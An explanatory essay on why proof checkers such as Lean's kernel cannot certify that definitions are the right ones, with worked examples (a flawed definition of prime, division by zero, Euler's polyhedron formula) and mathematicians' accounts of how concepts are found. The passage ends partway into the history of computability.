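# Choosing definitions in mathematics and computer science, and why proof checking cannot certify the choice

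## What a definition is and what a proof checker checks

In mathematics and computer science, a definition fixes what a term means, and a proof shows that a statement follows from definitions and axioms. Many people in both fields believe that finding the right definitions is often the hardest part of a problem, and that a proof-checking program cannot determine whether the definitions are right, though others dispute both claims.

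The dispute has become practical because machines now produce proofs that nobody can read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he released roughly 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary written proof. A day later the non-profit that develops Lean, the language of that code, reported "full confidence" in the result after running its checker. How the checker works determines what such a run establishes.

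### How a proof checker works

Lean is a proof assistant: software in which people write mathematics in a formal language, with a large shared library called Mathlib. At its core sits a small program, the kernel, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. That core is the proof checker. A formal development contains definitions, statements and proofs, and two lines of Lean are enough to show all of them:

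```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_two : double 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The first line defines double, a function that takes a natural number n and returns n + n. In the second line, the text between the colon and := is the statement, double 2 = 4. The word after := is the proof. It is short for "reflexivity", the rule that everything equals itself.

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checker, describes how the kernel handles such lines. The kernel keeps a table of every declaration accepted so far. When a new one arrives, the kernel confirms that the name is free and that the statement is well formed, with no unbound variables. Then it works out what the proof proves and compares that with the statement. Here the proof establishes that double 2 equals double 2, so the kernel must check whether the second "double 2" is the same as 4. It looks up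 "double" in the table, replaces the name with its definition, gets 2 + 2, and computes 4. The two sides agree, so the kernel adds the theorem to the table. If the statement had been double 2 = 5, the kernel would have stopped with an error.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it makes no difference whether a person, a search program or an AI system produced it, or how. The kernel is also small enough for other people to write their own. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a checker written in Lean itself that can recheck all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. Independent versions matter because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a July fix for a bug that let malicious code pass off a false theorem as proved.

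If one character in the example is changed so that the definition reads n * n, "double" now means "square". The kernel still accepts the file with the same statement and proof, because two times two is also four. Even a kernel with no bugs could not detect this error, because its only information about "double" is the definition.

The Lean reference manual makes the same distinction between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks, all of which assume that the formal statement is the intended one. In the strictest, a person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement. The manual lists human error in the trusted file as a remaining risk.

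*Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines from the Lean community for people who announce formal proofs, warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and have something that is not the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathlib contains a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that its maintainers have compared with the mathematics. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem.

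A milder mismatch came to light in October 2026. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with an accompanying Lean proof. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the theorem probably holds. But the kernel had checked only the code, and readers of the paper had assumed that the check also covered the paper's argument.

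### The two rules for an explicit definition

A checker can afford to be this permissive about definitions because of two logical properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) states precisely. Let L be the language before the definition and L⁺ the same language with one new term added. If the new term is a predicate P, its definition has the form

P(x) :⇔ φ(x)

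where φ is a formula of L that does not contain P and has no free variable except x. Write ⊢ for "proves". Then:

- **Eliminability.** For every formula A of L⁺ there is a formula B of L such that L⁺ ⊢ A ↔ B.
- **Conservativeness.** For every formula A of L, if L⁺ ⊢ A, then L ⊢ A.

The first property holds because any occurrence of P(t) can be replaced by φ(t). The second follows from making the same replacement throughout a proof. Suppose a proof uses the definition to establish a statement A that does not mention P. Replacing every P(t) with φ(t) turns each appeal to the definition into φ(t) ↔ φ(t), which is a logical truth, and leaves A unchanged. The result is a proof of A in the old language. Logicians call an addition of this kind a conservative extension.

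For example, if a definition of this form makes 0 = 1 provable, then it was already provable from the old axioms, and the fault lies in them. So such a definition cannot be false, because it makes no claim in the old vocabulary.

Without the restriction on variables, a definition can lead to a contradiction. The encyclopedia's example of a bad definition is G(x) :⇔ x > y and x < 10, where y appears only on the right. The number 5 is a G when y = 0 but not when y = 7, which is a contradiction. For a definition of a function, exactly one value must also exist for every input.

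Proof assistants enforce conditions like these, but have occasionally failed to. In *The concept of definition*, Paulson describes a 2015 case in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Kunčar and Popescu found that Isabelle would accept a type whose members were True and a constant c, together with a definition of c as "this type has more than one member". If c is true, the type has a single member, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two members, so c is true. The definition was circular, so it could not be eliminated by substitution. Isabelle's developers tightened the rules in the next version, and users lost no existing work. Paulson writes that people now expect even a lousy definition not to introduce inconsistency, but users still have to take responsibility for what they define.

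### A worked example: 1 as a prime number

Suppose someone who is formalising number theory copies down the schoolroom phrase that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself:

Prime\*(p) :⇔ for every d, if d divides p, then d = 1 or d = p

The usual definition adds that p is greater than 1. Without that clause, 1 qualifies because its only divisor is 1, though 0 still fails because 2 divides it. The definition without the clause obeys both rules. "Prime\*(1)" unfolds into a sentence about multiplication alone: for every d, if d times some k is 1, then d = 1. This sentence is true, and the checker accepts a proof of it.

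Many other true theorems follow from this definition. There are infinitely many Prime\* numbers, and all of them except 2 are odd. Euclid's lemma also holds: if a Prime\* number divides a product ab, it divides a or b, which is trivial for 1. A library could use this definition for quite a while without anyone noticing that it includes 1.

Then somebody tries to prove unique factorization, the theorem that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors. Under Prime\*, 6 can be written as 2 · 3, 1 · 2 · 3, or 1 · 1 · 2 · 3, so factorizations still exist but are no longer unique. The checker will reject every attempt to prove the theorem for Prime\* and will accept a proof of its negation.

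None of this makes Prime\* false. A number is prime in the usual sense exactly when it is Prime\* and different from 1, so every theorem about one concept translates into a theorem about the other. Unique factorization, for example, becomes a theorem about Prime\* numbers other than 1. But mathematicians would have to repeat that exception in many theorems. Someone noticed the mistake only because they already expected unique factorization to hold. A person without that expectation would have had a library of correct proofs and no sign that the definition was a poor choice.

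### Empty definitions and division by zero

Prime\* includes one number too many, but a definition can also include nothing. Paulson warns that a proof that all widgets are stable is not worth much if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable.

A one-character typo can leave a definition that nothing satisfies. Suppose we define a least number as a natural number n such that n ≤ m for every natural number m. The only least number is 0. If we type < instead of ≤, n would have to be smaller than itself, so no least number exists. We can then prove both "every least number is even" and "every least number is odd" without contradiction, because there are no least numbers.

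Lean's treatment of division by zero is a deliberate case of a definition that departs from ordinary usage. Textbooks leave 1/0 undefined. In Lean a function returns a value for every input of its type, and the library sets x/0 = 0, a convention that other proof assistants share. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article contains a definition that does just this:

y/x = z :⇔ (x ≠ 0 and y = x · z) or (x = 0 and z = 0)

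Exactly one z satisfies the right-hand side for each x and y, so the definition meets both rules and cannot introduce a contradiction. It also saves work. Paulson notes that (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z now holds without first proving that z is nonzero. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the public record of Lean users' discussions, Sébastien Gouëzel gives a more substantial example, a change-of-variables formula for integrals that holds even for functions with no integral, because both sides then equal the same junk value, 0.

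Readers of a theorem have to keep in mind the convention that x/0 = 0. Under it, "There are numbers x > y with x/z = y/z" is a theorem, since z can be 0, but a worthless one. Similarly, a formal result that a/b = 0 does not show that a = 0, since b might be 0. James Hanson objects in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that mathematicians talk about undefined quantities all the time, and that one should not equate mathematics with whatever is easy to formalise in Lean's kind of logic. That is a fair point about usage, but the alternatives also have drawbacks. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, rejects a logic with a third truth value for undefined formulas, partly because it would mean giving up classical logic.

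### Adequacy and fruitfulness

After a proof checker accepts a definition, people can still question its adequacy and its fruitfulness. A definition is adequate if it captures the informal notion it was meant to capture, and fruitful if it leads to worthwhile theorems, new questions or links between fields.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one explication. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains, he judged the replacement by four standards, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be exact, similar to the old one in the uses that matter, and fruitful, for instance in stating general laws. Among candidates that meet these three standards equally well, the simplest is best. Similarity is roughly what adequacy means here. Writing a definition in Lean makes it exact, but a checker's verdict has no bearing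 on the other standards.

Similarity and fruitfulness do not always go together. In Carnap's example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept served research better, giving up some similarity for fruitfulness. A definition can also have similarity without being fruitful. The formal definition of "a number whose decimal digits include exactly three sevens" captures the phrase perfectly, but it is hard to imagine anyone building a theory on it.

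Mathematicians also accept definitions that give them the properties they need but have unintended consequences. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Under this definition, two pairs are equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal, which is the only property people need from pairs. The definition also implies that x is a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of what people mean by "pair".

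Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject. Carnap answered that the original problem often arose from the vagueness of the original words, so nothing is lost when it disappears. His answer works better for some philosophical puzzles than for a mathematician who asked for a proof about primes and received one about Prime\*. Carnap also held that there is no single correct replacement. Howard Stein pointed out that we can't ask which candidate suits a purpose better in the language of any of the candidates, so we need another language to compare them.

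Some definitions have no earlier notion to match. As Paulson observes, horses exist whether or not anybody defines them, but nobody had thought of the abstract structure called a group before Galois. For such a new concept, adequacy hardly applies, and the choice of definition depends almost entirely on fruitfulness.

This also explains an apparent contradiction in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. They called definitions mere typographical conveniences, but in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, they also said that a definition may "express a notable advance" and that the definitions in their book are "what is most important". The first remark concerns provability, since a definition lets us prove nothing new in the old vocabulary, while the other two concern what people can do once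 they have the definition.

### Definitions in the statement and auxiliary definitions

How much harm a bad definition can do depends on where it appears. Euclid's theorem, for example, is that for every number n there is a prime greater than n. One proof uses the factorial n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves remainder 1, so every prime factor of n! + 1 is greater than n.

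The theorem's statement uses the definition of "prime", so a reader must understand that definition to know what the theorem means. "Factorial" is an auxiliary definition, which only the proof uses. Suppose the author defines the factorial incorrectly. If the faulty version still yields a positive number that every number from 1 to n divides, the proof still works and the theorem is unaffected. Otherwise, the proof fails and the checker rejects it. Either way, the mistake leads nobody to a false belief about primes. By eliminability, one could also replace every use of "factorial" with its definition, which would make the proof longer.

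A proof checker can accept a theorem even when the definition of "prime" is wrong. If someone mistakenly defines "prime" as "odd number", the statement "there are arbitrarily large primes" means only that there are arbitrarily large odd numbers. That is trivially true, and the checker accepts a proof of it.

A definition can be auxiliary in one theorem and part of the statement of another. Factorial is used only in the proof of Euclid's theorem, but it appears in the statement of Wilson's theorem: a number p greater than 1 is prime exactly when p divides (p − 1)! + 1.

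The definitions in a statement also depend on the definitions beneath them. "Prime" rests on "divides", which rests on multiplication. In research mathematics the layers go much deeper. Schemes are basic objects of modern algebraic geometry, and when Ramon Fernández Mir formalised their definition in a proof assistant, the write-up was a 56-page Master's dissertation. To know what a formal theorem about schemes means, a reader has to trust or inspect every layer. *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that a dishonest author could exploit this by altering a definition so far down that no referee will look at it, or by using look-alike characters to hide the change on screen. A minimal checker would not catch this, because the altered development is logically sound.

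## The case from mathematics that finding the concepts is the hard part

A person who formalises "prime" already knows what a prime is and only has to write the definition correctly. In research, mathematicians may have a question before anyone has defined the concept needed to answer it. Several leading mathematicians report that finding such a concept took most of the effort and that the proof then came fairly easily.

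### A chessboard and seven bridges

In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. uses a domino puzzle to show what a new concept can do. Two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a plain 8 × 8 grid, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares. Every attempt fails, but one failed attempt reveals almost nothing about the others. Colouring the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard, explains why they all fail. The removed corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and no arrangement can work.

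Colouring also leads to a question that would be hard to think of from the domino placements alone. If we remove one black square and one white square, wherever they are, can dominoes always cover the rest? Ralph Gomory found a short proof that they can. It uses a closed path that visits each of the 64 squares once, always stepping to an adjacent square. Colours alternate along the path, so removing one square of each colour leaves stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes laid end to end can fill.

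The Königsberg bridge problem has the same structure. Seven bridges joined four pieces of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. In 1735 Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker leaves a piece of land as often as she enters it, unless the walk starts or ends there. Any piece of land where the walk neither starts nor ends therefore needs an even number of bridges. The four pieces of land had 5, 3, 3 and 3 bridges. All four numbers are odd, and a walk has only two ends, so the walk is impossible. Mathematicians now call each piece of land a vertex and its number of bridges the vertex's degree. Counting degrees shows that no such walk exists in any city where more than two of them are odd.

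Asvin G. distinguishes implicit concepts from explicit ones. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's feeling that a position is dangerous, changes which moves a solver tries first. An explicit concept, such as colour or degree, adds a move that did not exist before. If each step of a ten-step proof has a hundred options, there are 100¹⁰ possible paths. Implicit concepts can narrow that search, but they don't let the solver take a step it has no way to express.

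He overstates the point when he writes that no computation with routes could have settled Königsberg. Seven bridges can be crossed in only 5,040 orders, and a patient person could check them all. Euler knew this, but thought the method too laborious, and useless for larger cases. Solving the chessboard puzzle without the concept of colouring takes an enormous amount of work on large boards. In 2004 Michael Alekhnovich published a proof that resolution, an inference rule designed for computers, needs exponentially long proofs for the puzzle as the board grows. The colouring argument takes the same few lines for a board of any size.

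### Euler's formula and the definition of a polyhedron

In both puzzles, the question was clear from the start, but mathematicians working on Euler's theorem about polyhedra found that they disagreed on what the theorem was about.

In 1750 Euler observed that in a solid with flat faces the number of vertices V, edges E and faces F satisfy V − E + F = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a tetrahedron gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. The philosopher Imre Lakatos retold the later history in *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64) as a dialogue between a teacher and some argumentative students. The teacher opens with a proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

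1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. F has fallen by one, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Take away triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal costs either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Again the total stays the same.

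One triangle is left at the end, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The students then produce solids for which the formula fails. One is a square picture frame with mitred corners. It has 8 vertices at the front and 8 at the back, 16 four-sided faces and 32 edges, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

Some of the students respond by redefining "polyhedron" so that the awkward solid no longer counts, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. Each new definition answers one counterexample and meets another:

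- A polyhedron is a solid whose surface consists of polygons. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.
- A polyhedron is a single surface made of polygons. But two tetrahedra joined along an edge give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3.
- In addition, exactly two polygons meet at each edge, and one can travel from any polygon to any other without passing through a vertex. But the picture frame satisfies this and gives 0.
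- In addition, through every point in space there is a plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. No plane through the middle of the frame's hole does so, which excludes the frame.

A student sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. A proof checker would then accept the theorem that every polyhedron satisfies this equation, but the theorem would be worthless because it would only restate the definition.

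One could also restrict the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The theorem is then true, but it excludes too many other solids that satisfy the formula. For example, if we replace one face of a cube with four triangles that slope inward to a point, the result is not convex, yet 9 − 16 + 9 = 2.

The teacher does better by looking for the step where Cauchy's proof breaks down. After we remove a face from the picture frame, the rest will not stretch flat. So we can turn the failed step into a definition and call a polyhedron simple if we can stretch it flat after removing one face. The dented cube is simple and the frame is not.

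Another counterexample is a large cube with a small cube in the middle of its top. The top becomes a ring-shaped face, and the count is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This surface can be stretched flat, but step 2 fails because a line from the inner rim of the ring to the outer rim adds an edge without dividing the face. So the theorem must also require faces without holes. Someone who only looked at polyhedra would have had little reason to single out either condition.

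The next advance was to explain the exceptions instead of excluding them. In 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier showed that a solid with g tunnels gives V − E + F = 2 − 2g. We can check this by gluing two picture frames together along an outer side. Separately they have 32 vertices, 64 edges and 32 faces. Gluing merges four pairs of vertices and four pairs of edges, and hides two faces. That leaves 28 − 60 + 30 = −2, which matches the formula for g = 2.

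Lhuilier's formula does not cover the two joined tetrahedra, but homology does. Henri Poincaré began this theory in the 1890s. It assigns a surface three numbers: b₀ counts its separate pieces, b₁ its independent loops that are not the boundary of any set of faces, and b₂ the regions of space it encloses. If no face has a hole, V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

| Surface | V − E + F | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
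| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cube with a cubical cavity | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Two tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Picture frame | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two frames glued together | 28 − 60 + 30 = −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With the right definitions, the proof takes a few lines. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a face is the ring of edges around it. When we add boundaries, anything that appears twice cancels. Let r₁ be the largest number of edges whose boundaries are independent, meaning that no boundary is a sum of others, and let r₂ be the same number for faces. Then

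b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂.

The r's cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, which leaves V − E + F. For the cube, r₁ = 7 and r₂ = 5, so b₀, b₁ and b₂ are 1, 0 and 1. For the picture frame, both r's are 15, which gives 1, 2 and 1.

Lakatos rearranged the history to suit his argument, so his dialogue is poor evidence about who thought of what, and when. But anyone can check the counts of vertices, edges and faces and see where Cauchy's argument fails. About 150 years separate Euler's observation from homology, which supports the claim that concepts are hard to find. However, the better definitions came out of attempts to prove something, which complicates that claim.

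### What mathematicians report about their own work

Lawrence Paulson, who has spent decades formalising mathematics, thinks the pattern is general. In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics* (2023), he writes that "the genius in mathematics typically lies in the definitions, not in the proofs". His example is Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a theorem about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by edges.

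Stating the lemma takes several definitions. If A and B are separate sets of vertices, the density d(A, B) is the number of edges between them divided by |A| · |B|, the largest number possible. The pair is ε-regular if d(X, Y) differs from d(A, B) by at most ε whenever X is a subset containing at least a fraction ε of A and Y is a subset containing at least a fraction ε of B. This means the edges between A and B are spread evenly. A division of the graph into parts is ε-regular if the irregular pairs of parts account for at most a fraction ε of all pairs of vertices. The lemma states that for every ε > 0 there is a number M such that any graph, however large, has an ε-regular division into at most M parts.

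The proof uses one more definition. The energy of a division into parts V₁, …, Vₖ of a graph with n vertices is

q = Σ (|Vᵢ| · |Vⱼ| / n²) · d(Vᵢ, Vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of parts. It always lies between 0 and 1. If a division is not regular, some pairs contain subsets X and Y with the wrong density, and splitting the parts along those subsets raises the energy by at least ε⁵. So the splitting must stop after at most 1/ε⁵ rounds, or 100,000 rounds when ε = 0.1. A good student can follow all of this. Paulson asks how anybody thought of regular pairs, or of energy, in the first place. Energy is an auxiliary definition, so the difficulty he describes is not confined to the definitions in a theorem's statement.

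In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes an example from his own work. As a research mathematician, he worked on Garside theory, which studies groups such as the group of braids by writing each element in a standard form. He considers Theorem 0.5 of his preprint on Garside categories his second-best result. Its proof took only a few pages once the preliminaries were in place, and those were easy too, since they mostly repeated older papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and finding a framework that could express it.

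The framework was valuable for reasons beyond that theorem. Bessis used his Definition 9.3 to settle a well-known problem in his field, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. The conjecture asserts that certain spaces are determined, up to continuous deformation, by the loops drawn in them. Other authors developed his language in a 700-page book. Bessis cautions that research isn't always like this. He was also writing to defend mathematics against the idea that a machine masters it by proving theorems, so he had a reason to choose a case where the theorem was easy.

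Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, made new definitions on a much larger scale. Quanta Magazine's *Two Researchers Are Rebuilding Mathematics From the Ground Up* quotes his memoir, in which he compares mathematicians to builders and calls a house beautiful if it "faithfully reflects the structure and beauty hidden in things". Elsewhere in the memoir he compares solving a problem to opening a nut. He preferred to leave the nut in water until the shell opened under the pressure of a hand, rather than attack it with a hammer and chisel.

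The Weil conjectures were the great test of that approach. They concern equations modulo a prime p, where one keeps only remainders after division by p. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 5 has eight solutions, or nine with the extra point at infinity. André Weil had proved that for a smooth curve this total differs from p + 1 by at most 2g√p, where g is the number of holes in the surface that the equation describes over the complex numbers, the same g as in 2 − 2g. In the example g = 1, so the total must lie between 2 and 10.

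In 1949 Weil conjectured similar laws in higher dimensions. He saw that many of them would follow from a counterpart of homology for equations modulo a prime, but nobody had one. Grothendieck and his collaborators constructed it, and most of the conjectures followed, but the deepest did not. Pierre Deligne proved that one in 1973 using an idea from classical number theory, without the further conjectures on which Grothendieck had hoped to base a proof. The new definitions were indispensable to Deligne's proof, but it also took a clever argument.

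Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, writes that he cares most about definitions, in a passage that Bessis reproduces from a blog post by Michael Harris. Scholze had a vague idea of diamonds, a kind of geometric object used in number theory, long before he could work with them. Finding the name took him several months, perhaps a year, and writing down the correct definition took another two or three years, because there were many close variants. He says that finding the definitions, not giving the proofs, was by far the main difficulty of his paper on diamonds.

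Scholze immediately qualifies this by adding that "it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". He says mathematicians have to find problems on which progress requires a new concept. His *Étale cohomology of diamonds* fits this description, since he gives as motivation some open problems about particular spaces and a conjecture by Laurent Fargues. The history of Euler's formula fits it too, with the picture frame as the problem.

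Scholze told an interviewer in 2021 that definitions must make interesting theorems easy to state and prove. He and Dustin Clausen have been trying to replace the definition of a topological space, one of the most successful in mathematics, which Felix Hausdorff published in 1914. A topological space is a set of points together with a choice of certain subsets, called open, that obey a few rules. This is enough to define continuity without a notion of distance. According to Quanta Magazine, Poincaré struggled because he lacked such a language, and results that once defeated great mathematicians now have very simple proofs.

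Topological spaces work badly with algebra. Consider two copies of the real numbers, one with the usual open sets and one in which every set of points is open, so that each number is isolated. The map that sends each number in the second copy to the same number in the first is continuous and matches the numbers one to one. For ordinary groups, such a map would show that the two are the same. Here they are different, because the reverse map is not continuous, and standard algebraic methods break down. Clausen and Scholze's replacement, the condensed set, avoids the problem by building continuous objects out of totally disconnected ones. In 2019 they used it to give a clean proof of coherent duality, an important theorem whose earlier proof was roundabout and technical.

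What these mathematicians spent years on was a concept, and a concept can have many wordings. Venkatesh (2025), in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines*, admits that he doesn't really know the axioms for a group. When he has to teach them, he thinks of examples and counterexamples and writes down properties until the two are firmly separated. He contrasts this with a one-line definition that William McCune verified with a theorem-proving program:

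x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

Any operations that satisfy this equation are the multiplication and inverse of a group. This definition is correct, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course. He also quotes Edward Huntington, who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century. Huntington asked why anyone would think of introducing a particular definition, and answered that we cannot learn the reason from mathematics as such.

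### The problem of hindsight

All these examples are successes. We remember degree and homology because they worked, while definitions that did not prove useful are usually forgotten along with the papers that used them. Even if good concepts contributed to many great results, we cannot infer from them how often the search for a concept succeeds.

Some of the forgotten definitions come from Huntington's own field. From about 1900, American mathematicians searched systematically for the best axioms for groups, geometries and other structures. Huntington defined a group with three axioms and soon afterwards with four, Eliakim Moore used five, and Leonard Dickson offered a different set of four. They checked that no axiom followed from the others. Oswald Veblen and Norbert Wiener also did such work. Venkatesh writes that the movement seems to have faded by around 1930, although computers later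 revived it. Few working mathematicians today could name any of these definitions, even though able people made them with care.

Shinichi Mochizuki's attempt to prove the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, is a more dramatic case. He spent years building a large and unfamiliar theory, and in 2012 he released papers in which he claimed that it gave a proof. The science review *Inference* (2019) compared his position with Grothendieck's and reported that several conferences on the theory had achieved little, with attendees complaining of too much material and too little time to question it. By then Scholze and Jakob Stix had objected to a central step. Learning a new theory can take years, which may be wasted if the proof fails.

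Hindsight can also hide how unpromising a good definition once looked. Scholze and Bhargav Bhatt wrote down what are now called condensed sets in a 2013 paper, in passing and without naming them. Scholze told Quanta Magazine that the sets felt like a weird aspect of the story that he didn't fully understand. Clausen reached the same notion independently and persuaded him to take it seriously. The definition was already in print, but someone had to recognise its importance. Scholze is still unsure how widely people will use it.

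Independent discovery is some evidence that good definitions are more than a matter of taste, because people who reach the same concept from unrelated problems are probably not just following a fashion. Clark Barwick and Peter Haine arrived at a close variant of condensed sets while working on a different question from Clausen's. Bessis found that his Definition 9.3 was essentially equivalent to an existing construction in algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

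### Clear statements with hard proofs

For some famous problems, the question was clear and the hard part was finding a proof. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Francis Guthrie posed the question in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 by showing that any counterexample must contain one of 1,482 configurations, none of which can occur in a smallest counterexample. The checking took over a thousand hours of computer time. A 1997 proof cut the list to 633, still far too many for most people to check by hand.

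The ternary Goldbach conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved it for all sufficiently large odd numbers. That left finitely many cases, but as late as 2002 the best known threshold was around 10¹³⁴⁶, too high for any computer to check every case below it. Harald Helfgott lowered the threshold to about 10²⁷, and computers checked the rest. His achievement was to sharpen the estimates in the circle method, a technique from the 1920s, enough to make this possible.

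In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Euclid could have understood the statement. Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had already shown that some such bound would follow if primes were spread evenly enough among the possible remainders on division, but the evenness required was slightly more than anyone could prove. Zhang proved a restricted version of this condition that was strong enough to give a bound. Within about a year, other mathematicians had reduced the bound to 246.

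These proofs also depend on concepts. Appel and Haken needed the notion of a reducible configuration, and the circle method was once a new idea. But if every useful idea counts as a concept, the claim that finding the concepts is the hard part cannot be wrong and has little content. A more informative question is whether the main obstacle was finding a new definition, and for Helfgott and Zhang it was not.

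Asvin G. adds that the balance between finding concepts and searching depends on who is solving the problem. People have small working memories and calculate slowly, so they build concepts until the remaining search is short enough for them. A solver with far more computing power might work through 1,482 cases and never look for a better idea. On this view, finding concepts is the hardest part for people partly because they need concepts to solve the problem at all.

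Mathematicians also differ about what they are trying to achieve. In his essay *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers distinguishes theory-builders, who tend to think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, from problem-solvers, who tend to think the reverse. He defends the problem-solvers, and combinatorics in particular, against the charge that their work is a collection of unrelated tricks. He argues that general ideas connect it, but that they are often loose principles that nobody would write down as a definition or a theorem.

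One such principle is to try a random choice when a good example ought to look evenly mixed. In 1947 Paul Erdős applied it to a question that amounts to asking whether every party of 100 guests must include ten who all know each other or ten who are all strangers. Flip a coin for each pair of guests to decide whether they know each other. There are about 17.3 trillion groups of ten. Each group contains 45 pairs, so the chance that all 45 flips come out the same is 2/2⁴⁵, or about one in 17.6 trillion. The expected number of groups whose flips all match is therefore about 0.98. Since this is less than 1, at least one outcome of the coin flips produces no such group, so a party of 100 need not include one. The proof needs no new kind of object, and the hard part was thinking of flipping coins.

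Still, the two cultures do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of difficulty. Szemerédi's regularity lemma, with its long chain of definitions, comes from combinatorics, and Deligne took his last step within Grothendieck's theory.

Looking at problems that were listed before anyone had solved them reduces the effect of hindsight. David Hilbert published a list of 23 such problems in 1900. The third was whether one can always cut a polyhedron into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into any other polyhedron of equal volume. Max Dehn soon showed that one cannot, by defining a new quantity, built from the edge lengths and the angles between faces, that cutting leaves unchanged. This quantity is zero for a cube but not for a regular tetrahedron. The seventh problem was whether numbers such as 2^√2 can be roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor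 Schneider proved in 1934 that they cannot, and no new definition was needed. The tenth was to find a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Nobody could prove that no such procedure exists until logicians defined "procedure" precisely in the 1930s, and the proof was not completed until 1970. Three problems are a small sample, but together with the other cases they support the claim that finding the concepts is often, though not always, the hard part.

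## The case from computer science, where the definition is the specification

The theorem that settled Hilbert's tenth problem contains the word "procedure", so a reader who wants to know what it rules out must decide whether that word is defined correctly. Computer scientists often face the same task because their new definitions tend to appear in the theorem statement itself. There they serve as specifications, precise statements of what a system must do or what no system can do. A proof shows that the specification holds, but someone still has to judge whether it is the right one.

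### Church, Gödel and Turing on computability

In the early 1930s Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, was developing the λ-calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. The number n becomes the instruction to apply a function n times, so 2 is λf.λx.f(f x). Doubling is the expression

λn.λf.λx. n f (n f x),

which applies f n times and then n times more. A function on the natural numbers is λ-definable if some expression computes it in this way. Early in 1934 Church proposed to Kurt Gödel that the functions a person can compute by following rules are exactly the λ-definable ones. Gödel called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", as Church told his former student Stephen Kleene in a letter of November 1935.

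The half of the proposal that says every λ-definable function is computable was easy to accept, because anyone can evaluate a λ-expression by following rules. The evidence for the other half, that every computable function is λ-definable, was that Church's group had found a λ-expression for every computable function they tried.

Evidence of that kind had misled people before. The primitive recursive functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They include addition, multiplication, powers and almost everything else in ordinary arithmetic. But in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that anyone can compute by following rules but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive.

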